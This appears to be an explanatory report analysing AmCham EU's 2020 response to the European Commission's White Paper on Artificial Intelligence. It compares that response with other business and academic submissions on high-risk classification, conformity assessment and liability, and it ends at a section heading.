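# AmCham EU's 2020 submission on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

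## The White Paper and the organisation that answered it

The American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU) is an association in Brussels that lobbies the EU institutions for American companies doing business in Europe. On 14 June 2020 it answered a public consultation on how the EU should regulate artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had opened the consultation in February with a white paper, a document that sets out policy options for comment before the Commission drafts a law. The Commission published its draft regulation, the AI Act, in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then amended it, and it became law in 2024.

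AmCham EU asked for new rules only for high-risk uses of AI, for reliance on existing sector law where possible, and for companies to check their own systems before launch. The Commission had already suggested some of this, so how much the submission could have changed depends on what the White Paper already contained.

### The consultation

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 19 February 2020, has two main parts, one on getting AI built and used and the other on regulation. In the first, the Commission proposed a flagship research centre, training programmes and help for small firms, and said it wanted to attract more than €20 billion of investment in AI each year over the next decade. It also published a separate report alongside the White Paper on product safety and liability, meaning who pays when a product does harm.

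The online questionnaire had three sections, covering support for AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability. AmCham EU's completed form, *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), shows how little room respondents had. Most questions called for a score from 1 to 5 or a choice from a short list. Nearly all the comment boxes were limited to 500 characters, about 80 words. Anyone with a longer argument had to upload it at the end as a file of no more than one megabyte, as AmCham EU did.

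The White Paper set a closing date of 19 May 2020, but the European Commission accepted responses until 14 June. AmCham EU submitted its response at 2 p.m. that day. Citizens inside and outside the EU, companies, governments, researchers and campaign groups could take part, and the Commission counted more than 1,200 responses to the questionnaire.

The form had at least one error. One question was whether respondents agreed with the approach to identifying high-risk AI in "Section 5.B" of the White Paper. That approach is in section 5.C, while section 5.B is about gaps in existing law.

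### Which uses would count as high-risk

The Commission noted that AI already had to comply with EU law on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety, but it saw several weaknesses. When nobody can reconstruct how a system reached a decision, a victim will struggle to prove that the decision broke the law. General product safety law covered products but not services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. A system that learns or receives updates after sale can also develop new dangers. The Commission therefore concluded that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed".

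Any such law would put mandatory requirements on high-risk AI only. The Commission proposed treating an AI application as high-risk only if it met both of two criteria.

The first is that the application must operate in a sector where significant risks are to be expected. The law would list all such sectors, and the EU would review the list from time to time. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, border control, the courts and social security.

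The second is that, within a listed sector, the application must be used in a way that is likely to create significant risk. The Commission suggested judging this by the effect on people, meaning whether the use has legal or similarly weighty consequences for someone's rights, poses a danger of injury, death or serious damage, or has effects that people cannot reasonably avoid. It gave the example of a hospital's appointment scheduling software. Healthcare would be a listed sector, but a fault in that software would not normally be dangerous enough to justify legislation.

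There were broad exceptions. AI used for recruitment, or in situations affecting workers' rights, would be high-risk in any sector. So would remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance in public places by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database, and "other intrusive surveillance technologies". The Commission added that it might treat some applications affecting consumers the same way. A supermarket chain that sorted job applications with AI would therefore have fallen under the new rules even if retail was not on the list of high-risk sectors.

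All of this was known before February, because a draft of the White Paper had leaked in mid-January. Gasparotti and Harta (2020), two analysts at the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, reviewed the draft in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*. They described three main options: a voluntary label, requirements for public authorities combined with special rules on facial recognition, and mandatory requirements for high-risk AI. For the last option, the Commission had already outlined a test with two criteria, sector and use, both of which had to be met. The analysts thought the Commission favoured this option, but warned that unless the law defined "high-risk" precisely, companies would have a reason to play down the dangers of their products to escape the rules.

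The leaked draft shows that the Commission had the idea of limiting new duties to high-risk AI at least five months before AmCham EU filed its answer, so the idea cannot have come from the submission. Businesses may still have influenced it earlier. Gasparotti and Harta mention a round of consultation before the draft that included companies.

### What high-risk systems would have to do

For applications that met the test, or fell under an exception, the European Commission listed six kinds of requirement:

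- Training data should be broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination, and should respect privacy.
- Companies should keep records of how they built, trained and tested the system and how they chose the data, and in some cases keep the data sets themselves.
- Those who deploy a system should learn what it is for, under what conditions it works and how accurate it is likely to be. Separately, people should know when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.
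- Systems should be robust and accurate, give reproducible results, cope with errors and withstand attempts to manipulate them.
- Humans should oversee the system, in a way that suits the use. A person might have to approve a refusal of social security benefits before it takes effect, whereas for a refused credit card a review afterwards might do.
- Remote biometric identification would have specific requirements of its own. The Commission put off the question of when, if ever, its use in public places was justified, and promised a European debate on it.

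The Commission wanted each duty to fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, with developers responsible for faults in design and deployers for dangers that arise in use. The duties would also apply to every company offering AI products or services in the EU, wherever it was based. This was among the more important passages for American firms. A system whose training data fell short might need re-training "in the EU" before it could be sold there.

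AI outside the high-risk group would face no new obligations. Its makers could apply for a voluntary quality label, but a company that used the label would have to meet its requirements.

### Conformity assessment

High-risk systems would also have to be shown to meet the requirements before anyone sold or used them. EU product law has a standard procedure for this, called conformity assessment. The legal commentary site Mondaq, in its account of the White Paper, describes it as a familiar "ex ante" (beforehand) test. The procedure comes in two forms, and much of the later argument was about which to use.

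Under the EU's Toy Safety Directive of 2009, the law in force at the time of the consultation, the maker of an electric toy train may do the whole assessment alone if it has fully followed European technical standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. It tests the train, assembles a technical file, signs a declaration that the train complies with the law and attaches the CE mark. If suitable standards don't exist, or the maker has departed from them, it must send the design documents and a sample to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for such work. The maker can sign the declaration and start selling the train only after the notified body has examined the documents and sample and issued a certificate.

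The legal safety requirements are the same on either route. The routes differ in whether someone without a stake in the sale checks the maker's work in advance, and in how much money and time that takes. In either case, once a train is on sale, public authorities can take it off the shelf, test it and order the maker to withdraw it, which is called market surveillance.

The Commission wrote in its White Paper on AI that an "objective, prior conformity assessment" would be necessary, possibly with checks of the algorithms and of the data sets used in the development phase. It wanted to use existing procedures for products where there were any and set up similar ones elsewhere. It later added that member states' notified bodies "could" carry out the assessments, and that independent assessment would increase trust. This reads like a preference for outside checks, but the Commission did not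 commit to them. In a footnote, it cited the EU's general 2008 decision on conformity assessment, which also includes procedures where the maker alone carries out the assessment.

The Commission also admitted that the advance checks used for toys fit AI imperfectly. Unlike a toy, an AI system that keeps learning changes after it is sold, so it may need repeated assessments over its lifetime. And some duties, such as giving users adequate information, are hard to verify in advance.

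The questionnaire let respondents choose self-assessment before launch, external assessment before launch, market surveillance afterwards, or a combination of checks before and after. The combined option did not specify who would do the checks before launch, so respondents who chose it could still disagree about whether those checks should be internal or external. AmCham EU specified in its comment box that it meant self-assessment.

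### Two meanings of "sectoral"

The word "sectoral" causes trouble in this debate because people use it for two separate ideas.

Lawmakers can regulate AI through sector-specific or horizontal rules. Sector-specific rules add AI provisions to the existing law of each field, and the authorities that already supervise that field enforce them. For example, the medical devices regulation would gain provisions on training data for diagnostic software, and aviation law would gain provisions on automated flight systems. Horizontal rules are a single AI law for every sector.

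The other idea is about which AI the rules cover. A horizontal law can use the sector as a filter, as in the White Paper's two-part test. Diagnostic software in a hospital would then come under the general AI law because healthcare is a listed sector and a wrong diagnosis can injure someone. It would have to meet the same provisions as high-risk AI in transport or energy.

A company can support the filter and still oppose a horizontal law, or the other way round. The European Commission proposed a new general framework with a sector filter, but wrote that matters already covered by existing law, such as medical devices, would stay under that law. A respondent's praise for a "sectoral approach" could therefore mean that it agreed with the Commission or that it wanted the general law dropped. The leaked draft had added to the confusion by using "sectorial" in a third sense, to describe requirements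 for public authorities.

### AmCham EU

AmCham EU began in 1962 as a panel of the American Chamber of Commerce in Belgium that monitored the European Economic Community, then known as the Common Market. According to AmCham EU's *About us*, it became an independent organisation in 2003/2004. It represents companies and says its purpose is to speak for American business "committed to Europe" on trade, investment and competitiveness.

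AmCham EU is separate from the US Chamber of Commerce, the large business lobby in Washington, though it is easily mistaken for the Chamber's Brussels branch. A position paper from one is therefore not a statement by the other. The US Chamber lobbies the American federal government, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by US Chamber of Commerce* covers its filings there. It also lobbies in Brussels and has its own entry in the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that try to influence EU decisions declare their budgets. The two organisations sometimes work together, and in March 2020 they jointly launched a yearly survey of the transatlantic economy.

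AmCham EU also represents companies other than the big technology firms. Its *Annual report 2020* lists board members from 3M, Johnson & Johnson, Procter & Gamble, UPS, J.P. Morgan, AT&T and First Solar, as well as the law firm Linklaters and the consultancy EPPA. The digital economy committee had a chair from AT&T, and the intellectual property committee had one from LVMH, the French luxury group. A text on AI for these members has to suit medical device makers and banks as well as software companies, which may help explain the appeal of existing sector law.

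AmCham EU had more than 160 member companies in 2023 and 169 at the end of 2025, a record according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 2020, the year of the AI submission, the chamber produced 84 position papers and met the private offices of 24 of the 27 commissioners. Its council of senior executives spoke with Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, in April, while the AI consultation was open, though the subject, according to the AmCham EU report, was the pandemic and the economic recovery. DeSmog, a site that tracks corporate lobbying, cites a 2021 academic analysis of register data that ranked the chamber the eighth most active corporate lobby in the EU between 2014 and 2019.

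AmCham EU declares relatively little spending on lobbying. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the German campaign group LobbyControl with Corporate Europe Observatory, lists AmCham EU at €1.5 million a year and the US Chamber at €3 million, based on register entries as of 11 May 2026. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, declared at least €6 million. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sponsored AmCham EU's 2026 gala, declared €9 million and €7 million for their own lobbying.

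These sums are rough because organisations declare a band and LobbyControl used the bottom of each. The register is also voluntary, has no fines, and contains errors in both directions. After the two groups complained in 2025, some registrants raised their figures by €2.45 million in total and others cut theirs by more than €23 million. The 2026 figure is also a poor guide to AmCham EU's spending when it answered the White Paper, because the combined declared budgets of the 15 largest cross-sector business lobbies rose by 38.9% between 2020 and 2026.

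## What AmCham EU asked for

Most of AmCham EU's answers are two to four sentences long, because the comment boxes had room for little more. The published copy of the form includes these comments but doesn't show which boxes AmCham EU ticked, so its scores from 1 to 5 are unknown. AmCham EU left some comment boxes empty, including the one for naming the use of AI that worried it most.

AmCham EU also uploaded a longer file, AI_supporting_document_final.pdf, which might fill some of these gaps. *Supporting document to the consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an AmCham EU web page, describes the file as added context and a more detailed account of members' views, but doesn't include its text. Searches found no copy of the file, so the answers on the form are the best evidence of what AmCham EU wanted in June 2020.

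### Existing law first

The Commission asked whether existing EU law could deal with the dangers of AI. AmCham EU answered that in many cases it could, though companies might need guidelines on how the law applied. For high-risk uses, it accepted that lawmakers might need to pass new legislation "in some sectors", or expand or clarify existing law. It gave the example of medical devices, which already had extensive rules for high-risk uses. Its reason was legal certainty. A company whose scanner software already has to comply with medical device law doesn't want a second law with different definitions.

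AmCham EU had already taken this position in November 2019. In its recommendations to the Croatian government, which was about to chair the Council of the EU, it asked member states to check whether existing law was fit for purpose before adding to it. In *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), it had said it wanted high-level principles, best practices, voluntary standards and existing regulation for AI. In its June answer, by contrast, AmCham EU conceded that new legislation might be necessary.

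AmCham EU overstated the findings of the European Commission's report on safety and liability when it cited the report for the claim that existing product safety law already covered the full range of AI risks. The Commission concluded that safety law protects against all kinds of risks from a product's use, but added that explicit provisions on new risks could give more legal certainty. It listed cyber threats and loss of connectivity among the risks that EU law did not explicitly address.

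### Risk judged by use

AmCham EU supported dividing AI into low-risk and high-risk. It asked that the focus "always" be on the specific use rather than on a broad class of application or technology, because the same application can be more or less dangerous depending on how a business uses it. For example, speech recognition is riskier when it transcribes a drug dose than when it transcribes a letter.

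AmCham EU's principle is close to the White Paper's second criterion but hard to reconcile with the exceptions. Read broadly, the recruitment exception would cover a program that finds free slots for job interviews, although it is no more dangerous than the hospital scheduling software in the Commission's example. AmCham EU's principle would exempt this program, but it would also give companies more room to argue that their own use is safe. Gasparotti and Harta had seen the same danger in a vague definition.

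AmCham EU also wanted regulators to weigh potential harm against social and economic benefits. The Commission's two criteria did not take benefits into account, so a diagnostic system that saves many patients and endangers a few would be classed as high-risk.

### Sector-specific or horizontal?

In its written answers, AmCham EU leaned towards sector-specific rules over horizontal ones, which is how the submission is commonly summarized. It mentioned new legislation only for "some sectors", gave medical device law as its example, and wanted existing regulators to carry out the checks after launch.

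AmCham EU did not reject a general AI law, and the word "horizontal" does not appear in its answers. It supported the two-level risk approach, which the Commission had proposed as part of a general framework. It asked for coordinated, harmonised and simple enforcement of "any future rules on AI". It wanted the rules on remote biometric identification, which companies and authorities can use in almost any sector, to follow the Commission's risk-based approach.

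AmCham EU's *Recommendations to the German Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (May 2020) weakens the summary further. In it, the chamber welcomed the White Paper for proposing a "risk-based, sector-specific approach", although the Commission had proposed a general framework that used sectors as a filter. So AmCham EU could call something "sector-specific" without meaning separate laws for each field. Others used the labels just as loosely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the same White Paper as "broad, horizontal" regulation in *What's Ahead for a Cooperative Regulatory Agenda on Artificial Intelligence?*. When AmCham EU summed up its position in spring 2021, in *EU proposes first-ever legal framework on Artificial Intelligence*, it asked for a risk-based approach specific to each use and did not mention sectors.

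AmCham EU wanted lawmakers to rely on existing law where they could, thought some sectors might need new law, and accepted a general category of high-risk AI. It did not say whether the duties for that category should go in one AI law or in separate laws for each sector.

### Checks before and after launch

Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* called mandatory conformity assessment before sale a core element of the Commission's plans. AmCham EU proposed self-assessment before launch, followed by market surveillance. It argued that conformity assessment in advance can hold back innovation and burden companies so much that they decide not to develop or launch new services in Europe. AmCham EU gave no figures or examples, though it had little room for them in its submission.

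The submission's wording is confusing. AmCham EU evidently used "ex-ante conformity assessment" to mean approval by an outside body, but self-assessment is also a form of conformity assessment. AmCham EU accepted checks on high-risk systems before launch, as long as companies did the checks themselves.

After launch, authorities would investigate "where problems are suspected", which suggests inquiries prompted by a complaint or an accident rather than routine inspections. AmCham EU tended to think that existing regulators were best placed to do this, as in medical devices, air transport and financial services. These examples are slightly awkward for an opponent of outside approval, because a new type of aircraft needs a certificate from the aviation authority before it can carry passengers, and riskier medical devices need one from a notified body. AmCham EU mentioned these fields only to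 say who should do the checks after launch, and did not ask the EU to abolish their existing approvals.

It also asked the Commission to consult companies again before deciding how to organise enforcement.

### Example: a hiring tool

Suppose a software company has developed a tool that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain wants to buy it. Under the White Paper, the tool would be high-risk because it is for recruitment. The developer trained it on records of past hires, most of whom were men. The developer hasn't noticed that, among equally qualified applicants, the tool recommends 30% of the men for an interview but only 20% of the women.

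If the law requires prior outside approval, the developer sends a notified body its documents on the training data, accuracy tests and human oversight. The notified body examines them, may also test the tool, and refuses a certificate if it finds the gap. The supermarket then has to wait while the developer corrects the tool, possibly by retraining it on other data, but no woman has lost an interview because of it. However, a developer with a faultless tool would also have to pay for the assessment and wait for the result, and might have to repeat it after a major update.

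Under AmCham EU's scheme, the developer itself checks whether the tool meets the legal requirements. A careful developer compares the results for men and women, finds the gap and fixes it, and the supermarket gets a sound tool sooner. If the developer skips the comparison or does it badly, the faulty tool goes on sale, and about 500 of the 5,000 qualified women who apply each month miss out on an interview until someone intervenes.

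An authority would first need a reason to suspect a problem. A woman who is rejected knows only about her own case, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many applications. It is also unclear which authority should act, because recruitment has no single regulator like those for aircraft or medicines. Equality bodies, data protection authorities and labour inspectors may all have some responsibility. AmCham EU's answers don't deal with such cases.

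The notified body might also miss the gap if it tested the tool on applicants quite unlike the supermarket's, and the women would again depend on market surveillance. How much protection is lost under AmCham EU's scheme therefore depends on how often outside assessors find faults that developers have missed, and AmCham EU offered no evidence on this.

### Biometric identification and the voluntary label

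AmCham EU wanted the EU to allow remote biometric identification and to issue guidance so that people would have confidence in it. It said specific requirements should apply "only to high risk applications", in line with the Commission's approach. But the Commission had said that remote biometric identification would always be high-risk, so this condition would make a difference only if some uses were not. AmCham EU was in effect asking for a softer rule, though it did not say which uses it would exempt.

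AmCham EU was doubtful about the voluntary quality label for low-risk AI but open to it. It wrote that a label might increase trust, but that the proposal was vague and hard to put into practice soon. It asked who would oversee the label, what would happen if a company had problems obtaining one, and whether the scheme would create a blanket requirement for all AI systems. The last concern is plausible even for a voluntary scheme, because small developers would have little choice if large customers refused to buy unlabelled software. AmCham EU suggested more work on the idea with everyone affected.

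### Who pays for damage

The Commission asked whether to amend the Product Liability Directive to cover AI better. The directive, a 1985 law, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by their defective products. AmCham EU replied that AI systems often involve a complex chain of producers and intermediaries, and that liability depends on the application and its context. It called joint liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any responsible company and leaves that company to recover the others' shares, unworkable. It also thought it made no sense to hold anyone liable for problems they did not know about or could not influence.

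This argument has some merit, because a company that makes image recognition software can't do much about a customer who installs it in an unsuitable machine. But if only one company in the chain can be liable, a victim who can't work out which one may get nothing. The Commission had pointed out that features of AI can make it hard to trace damage back to a person, and was considering whether to ease the burden of proof.

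Taken literally, AmCham EU's objection applied to existing law as well as to new rules. The 1985 Product Liability Directive already made producers liable without proof of fault, and jointly liable when several were liable for the same damage.

### Research partnerships and the uptake of AI

AmCham EU asked twice for public-private research partnerships to be open to all companies, wherever they were headquartered. On the form, it gave no reason beyond broad participation. In its recommendations to the German Presidency, it asked for the same openness at a planned EU cybersecurity centre, arguing that relevance and excellence should decide who takes part and that excluding foreign firms without national security grounds would make the EU less attractive to investors. Its members included Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, which had an obvious interest in the request because they might otherwise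 have had no access to the partnerships.

AmCham EU opposed the Commission's flagship research centre, which it expected to draw money and skilled people away from existing centres. It was more interested in getting companies and governments to use AI, because adoption in Europe was still low. It proposed an "Adopt AI" programme linked to EU regional and digital funds, along with training for workers whose jobs would change.

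### The September response

On 23 July 2020 the Commission published an inception impact assessment, a short outline of options that precedes the full impact assessment. Its four options ranged from no change to binding requirements for all AI applications, and the Commission took comments until 10 September, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020). AmCham EU (2020) had space for fuller arguments in its response, dated 10 September, and had changed some of its positions.

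AmCham EU had become firmer about conformity assessment. Its May recommendations had asked for clarity about assessments before launch, and in June it had warned that they can hold back innovation. It now told the Commission not to impose them, because they could become barriers to market entry. It still proposed self-assessment followed by market surveillance instead, so its request had barely changed. If the Commission did impose requirements before launch, AmCham EU said, developers would need technical standards, test protocols and notified bodies with enough expertise and capacity, and the law should take account of whether these were available.

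AmCham EU changed its mind about labelling. In June it thought a label might help if someone worked out the details, but in September it did not believe labelling could be effective across such a broad range of AI products and services.

The argument about training data was new, because the June form had collected only a score on that subject. AmCham EU accepted that the results of an AI system are often only as good as its data, but it opposed uniform data requirements and wanted companies to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure quality and reduce bias. It wanted the law to test outputs instead, because the output determines what happens to people. An assessor would run the system on a benchmark dataset, a standard set of test cases, and check whether the results were within an acceptable range.

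This would work quite well for the hiring tool. An assessor could give it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the rankings, which would reveal the bias whatever its cause. But a test reveals only the faults it covers. If all the invented applicants are under 40, the assessor won't discover a bias against older people. Someone who examines the training data might notice that it includes almost nobody over 50. A law could require both checks. AmCham EU's arguments against rigid rules and unattainable targets for data don't rule out examining the data.

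AmCham EU also objected to making companies retrain their systems on European data, which it said would lower the quality of the results. It wanted the legal duties for a system in use to fall on the operator that had trained it further, rather than on the original producer. If the supermarket kept training the hiring tool on its own managers' decisions, and the tool began to favour men as a result, the supermarket would be responsible. That seems fair, but less so if the tool already had the fault when the supermarket bought it. AmCham EU also described self-assessment before launch as a job for the entities "using" high-risk applications. Here that would be the supermarket, which knows much less than the developer about how the tool works.

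AmCham EU also asked for a narrow definition of AI that would focus strictly on high-risk applications. This conflates whether something is AI with whether it is dangerous, two questions the Commission had kept separate. AmCham EU had, however, become somewhat more open to regulating facial recognition. In June it had asked for guidance, with specific requirements only for high-risk uses. It now supported a public dialogue that "could lead to targeted legislation", and asked the Commission to consult industry further.

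## How other businesses and their critics answered

Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, a news item for the legal journal eucrim, reported figures from the Commission's first summary of the consultation answers. About 42.5% of respondents wanted to limit new rules to high-risk AI, as AmCham EU did, while 30.6% were sceptical of that limit and roughly 27% took neither side. About 90% feared that AI would lead to violations of fundamental rights. On liability, where AmCham EU had mostly raised objections, 60.7% wanted to revise the Product Liability Directive to cover certain AI applications. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these shares are a poor guide to general European opinion.

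Respondents' written comments suggest some of their reasons. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 6,667 comments on 18 questions in a report for the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The project leader came from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, which worked with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. On whether existing law was enough, 47 respondents wrote that it had gaps or that the EU needed new legislation, 24 warned against overregulation, and 39 thought they needed more research before they could say.

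Respondents were just as divided on compliance checks. Asked about other ways to enforce the rules, 19 proposed assessing the effect on fundamental rights, 14 favoured self-assessment and 11 wanted independent bodies or experts. A follow-up question drew 32 comments in favour of independent outside assessment and 29 against overly burdensome procedures. Campaign groups had coordinated some of these answers, and the numbers are very small compared with the total number of responses, so they are better evidence of which arguments people made than of how many people held them.

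### The position papers

Renda and colleagues also analysed 408 position papers that respondents had uploaded. They recorded up to three central points from each, without a preset list of topics. Any further points were not counted, so the figures from this exercise are minimums. The researchers then checked all the papers again for four specific subjects: the definition of AI, costs, supervising institutions and the requirements for high-risk systems.

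The most common complaint was that the Commission's definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed work. It appeared in at least 74 papers, or 18%, from every type of respondent. Some of these respondents thought the definition too broad, others thought it too narrow, and many thought two levels of risk were too few, so the 74 papers can't all be counted as support for a narrower law.

Businesses were less hostile to the proposed requirements than the more outspoken submissions suggest. At least 31% of business papers broadly agreed with the Commission's approach, while only 3.7% argued that new rules or requirements were unnecessary. The 31% did not necessarily accept outside checks, since a company can agree to test its training data and still object to a notified body inspecting the results. Costs came up less often than one might expect from AmCham EU's warnings, and up to 74% of business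 papers did not explicitly mention them.

Two of AmCham EU's September arguments were already common in June. Respondents had told the Commission that retraining systems on European data alone would lower their quality, and that testing a system's results was better than assessing its training data. AmCham EU may have added weight to these arguments, but the Commission could have got them from several other sources.

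### Four business submissions

The US Chamber of Commerce, DIGITALEUROPE (2020), which represents the digital industry in Brussels, and Bitkom, the German digital industry association, answered the same questions as AmCham EU. Razis (2020), then a director at the US Chamber, summarised its response. Google described its filing in a blog post, *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper*. Google was a member of AmCham EU, so its filing was not entirely independent of AmCham EU's.

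| Submission | Legal form | Test for high-risk AI | Checks before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmCham EU | Existing law first, new law in some sectors if necessary | Specific use, weighed against benefits | Self-assessment |
| Razis, for the US Chamber | Full review of existing law before any new rules | Case by case, weighing likelihood and scale of harm against benefits | Objects to a new approval regime |
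| DIGITALEUROPE | Existing sector law, with narrow additions | Specific use, type of deployer, business or consumer setting | Internal governance, and existing sector procedures |
| Google | Existing reviews, extended to AI | Accepts the risk-based approach, wants a more careful definition | Existing reviews, or self-assessment where no rules clearly apply |
| Bitkom | Sector rules, no dedicated AI law | Case by case, compared with not using AI | Enforcement without bottlenecks |

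AmCham EU was among the more accommodating business groups on legal form, since it never ruled out a general AI law. Bitkom ruled one out, arguing that law should be neutral between technologies. On this view, if a program that ranks job applicants discriminates against women, it shouldn't matter whether a machine learned the rule or a programmer wrote it. That principle is reasonable for banning discrimination, but less helpful for proving it when nobody can reconstruct a learning system's decision.

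The US Chamber wanted the Commission to put investment ahead of an "ambitious framework" for high-risk AI and to review all relevant EU and national law before going further. Razis also questioned the Commission's premise that people were slow to adopt AI because they didn't trust it. Bitkom shared that doubt and attributed slow adoption more to costs and legal uncertainty. Both the Chamber and Bitkom mainly wanted proof that the EU needed the White Paper's regulation, rather than a lighter version of it.

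All four wanted a finer risk test. Razis said the Commission was categorising "entire sectors and applications" as high-risk. This criticism was unfair about sectors, because the second criterion was meant to exclude low-risk uses within them, such as the hospital's scheduling software. DIGITALEUROPE made a more useful suggestion, to distinguish between business customers and consumers. A manufacturer that buys fault-detection software can test it and negotiate a contract, while someone whose bank uses AI to refuse them a loan can do neither.

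Bitkom wanted regulators to count the costs and risks of not using AI. These matter a great deal in deciding whether to allow a system that prevents more car crashes than it causes. They are a weaker reason to exempt the system from checks, because someone has to establish that it does prevent more than it causes.

The US Chamber expected approval before launch to become a "significant bottleneck". It predicted that small companies without the time or money for it would avoid high-risk fields or launch abroad, and that developers would be reluctant to let outsiders inspect their algorithms and data. DIGITALEUROPE called prior assessment "challenging in practice" but accepted it within existing procedures, such as those for medical devices and for approving new vehicle types.

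Google's position was closest to AmCham EU's, and it explained more clearly how the parts would fit together. It proposed expanding existing regulatory reviews to cover AI. For the "(probably) rare" high-risk uses that no existing rules obviously covered, companies would follow official guidance, assess their own systems and document the risks, possibly with further scrutiny after launch. Recruitment software would probably fall into this group, even though it is common.

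### A sharper attack on prior assessment

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, went further than any of the four. In its *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission’s White Paper* (2020), ITIF accused the Commission of applying the precautionary principle, under which innovators must prove a product safe before selling it. ITIF thought this approach rested on exaggerated fears, because market forces would stop most flawed systems from spreading.

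Market forces correct faults best when the customer suffers from them. A hospital that buys a bad diagnostic tool may notice and complain. But a supermarket that uses a hiring tool biased against women still fills its vacancies, and the women it overlooks are not the developer's customers. ITIF's argument is weakest in cases like this, which were a large part of the Commission's concerns.

ITIF's practical objections were better. Under EU product law, the notified bodies that assess products must be in a member state, so an American developer who needed outside approval would have to get it in Europe, even if a competent American laboratory had already tested the system. ITIF saw this as a trade barrier and warned that other governments might copy it and use it against European firms. It also expected assessors to demand source code, and it pointed out that the EU had too few testing bodies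 for its new medical device rules.

The Commission's own contractors, Renda and colleagues, agreed about capacity. They found suitable notified bodies to be in "extremely short supply" and reported that testing software exhaustively is considered impossible. This is a serious problem for requiring outside approval of every high-risk system from the first day, though legislators could phase in the requirement or train more assessors. ITIF itself accepted that some government-approved testing might have a role in particular sectors.

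### Where business disagreed with itself

Businesses split most clearly over the voluntary label for low-risk AI. Renda and colleagues found that at least 11 business associations and three small or medium-sized companies doubted it, mainly because of the cost or because they didn't expect it to work, while at least four large companies tended to favour it. One likely reason is that a large company can spread the cost of a label over many products and already has staff to do the paperwork. DIGITALEUROPE called the label "premature". AmCham EU held a similar position in June, before turning against the label.

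Company size may also have affected views on the sector filter. At least five business associations and large companies opposed using sectors to identify high-risk AI and preferred to look at context. Of the three smaller companies that mentioned risk assessment, two supported the sector approach. Three companies are too few to prove much, but the preference makes sense because a company can check a list of sectors itself but may need a lawyer for a case-by-case test.

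Some car makers disagreed with AmCham EU on the issue that mattered most to it. They were among the 32 respondents who favoured independent outside assessment, along with the campaign groups that had coordinated their answers. Car makers already need official approval before they can sell a new type of vehicle, so an outside check would have been less of a change for them than for a software company. It might also have reassured them about AI components they bought from others. But some respondents cited the automotive industry's strict existing controls as a reason not to add a second set.

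A smaller disagreement concerned research funding. Bitkom fully supported the flagship research centre that AmCham EU opposed, provided that the centre coordinated existing networks. DIGITALEUROPE preferred linking existing centres to building a new one.

### The case against self-assessment

Researchers mostly from Cambridge wanted the Commission to keep its plan for outside checks and "not water it down". In *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2020), Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed that independent testing centres assess high-risk systems before launch, with market surveillance afterwards for software updates and systems that keep learning. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that works on threats to humanity, published the response. The researchers argued that since the builder of a bridge must first meet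 strict requirements, it would be odd to ask less of the self-driving car that crosses it.

The researchers gave three reasons why developers shouldn't be "marking their own homework". Small firms would be at a disadvantage if each had to build its own assessment system. Developers often know a lot about their software but little about the harm it could do, so it would be better to build up expertise on harm in dedicated centres. Self-assessment had also already failed at Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon, among others.

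Volkswagen used software to detect and cheat official emissions tests on its diesel cars. The example is a reason to distrust manufacturers, but it also shows that an outside test can fail when the manufacturer knows what the test looks like.

The argument about small firms is the opposite of the US Chamber's, which was that small firms couldn't afford outside approval. On cost alone the Chamber probably has the stronger argument, because a developer must still test its system and write the documentation before going to a testing centre. Belfield and colleagues tried to meet the objection by having the centres advise small companies throughout, as well as passing or failing their systems. They answered the worry about trade secrets by demanding strict confidentiality and cybersecurity at the centres. On training data they were close to the business side. They thought testing a system against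 clear benchmarks would often be enough, but assessors would sometimes need to see the data.

The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, doubted that conformity assessment was the right approach. Kak, Richardson and Dobbe (2020), in *Submission to the European Commission on "White Paper on AI"*, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" instead. An impact assessment of a supermarket's hiring tool would start with whether the supermarket should use it at all, and would give the people affected a say. Public authorities might pay members of the community to sit on the bodies that decide.

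Industry groups thought even the Commission's simpler procedure was too burdensome. The Computer and Communications Industry Association warned against "lengthy, bureaucratic approval processes", as Stolton (2020) reported in *Stakeholders weigh in on EU's future AI plans*, and the Center for Data Innovation, a research group, called the planned assessments "onerous and counterproductive". Impact assessments with public participation would almost certainly take longer. They are easier to justify for a city's welfare system, which people cannot avoid, than for every business that buys software.

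Kak and colleagues also drew on experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They cited a finding by two digital rights groups, EDRi and Access Now, that letting organisations assess their own risk had left significant loopholes and given them too little guidance. That finding concerns companies deciding whether their systems are risky enough for the strict rules to apply, whereas AmCham EU wanted companies to assess whether systems already classed as high-risk complied with those rules.

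A developer that judges its own hiring tool to be low-risk never reaches the compliance check. Belfield and colleagues objected that letting companies make that first judgement would leave them unsure of their obligations. Business groups had asked for both legal certainty and a case-by-case test in the same submissions, without explaining how to get both.

### Uses that critics wanted to stop

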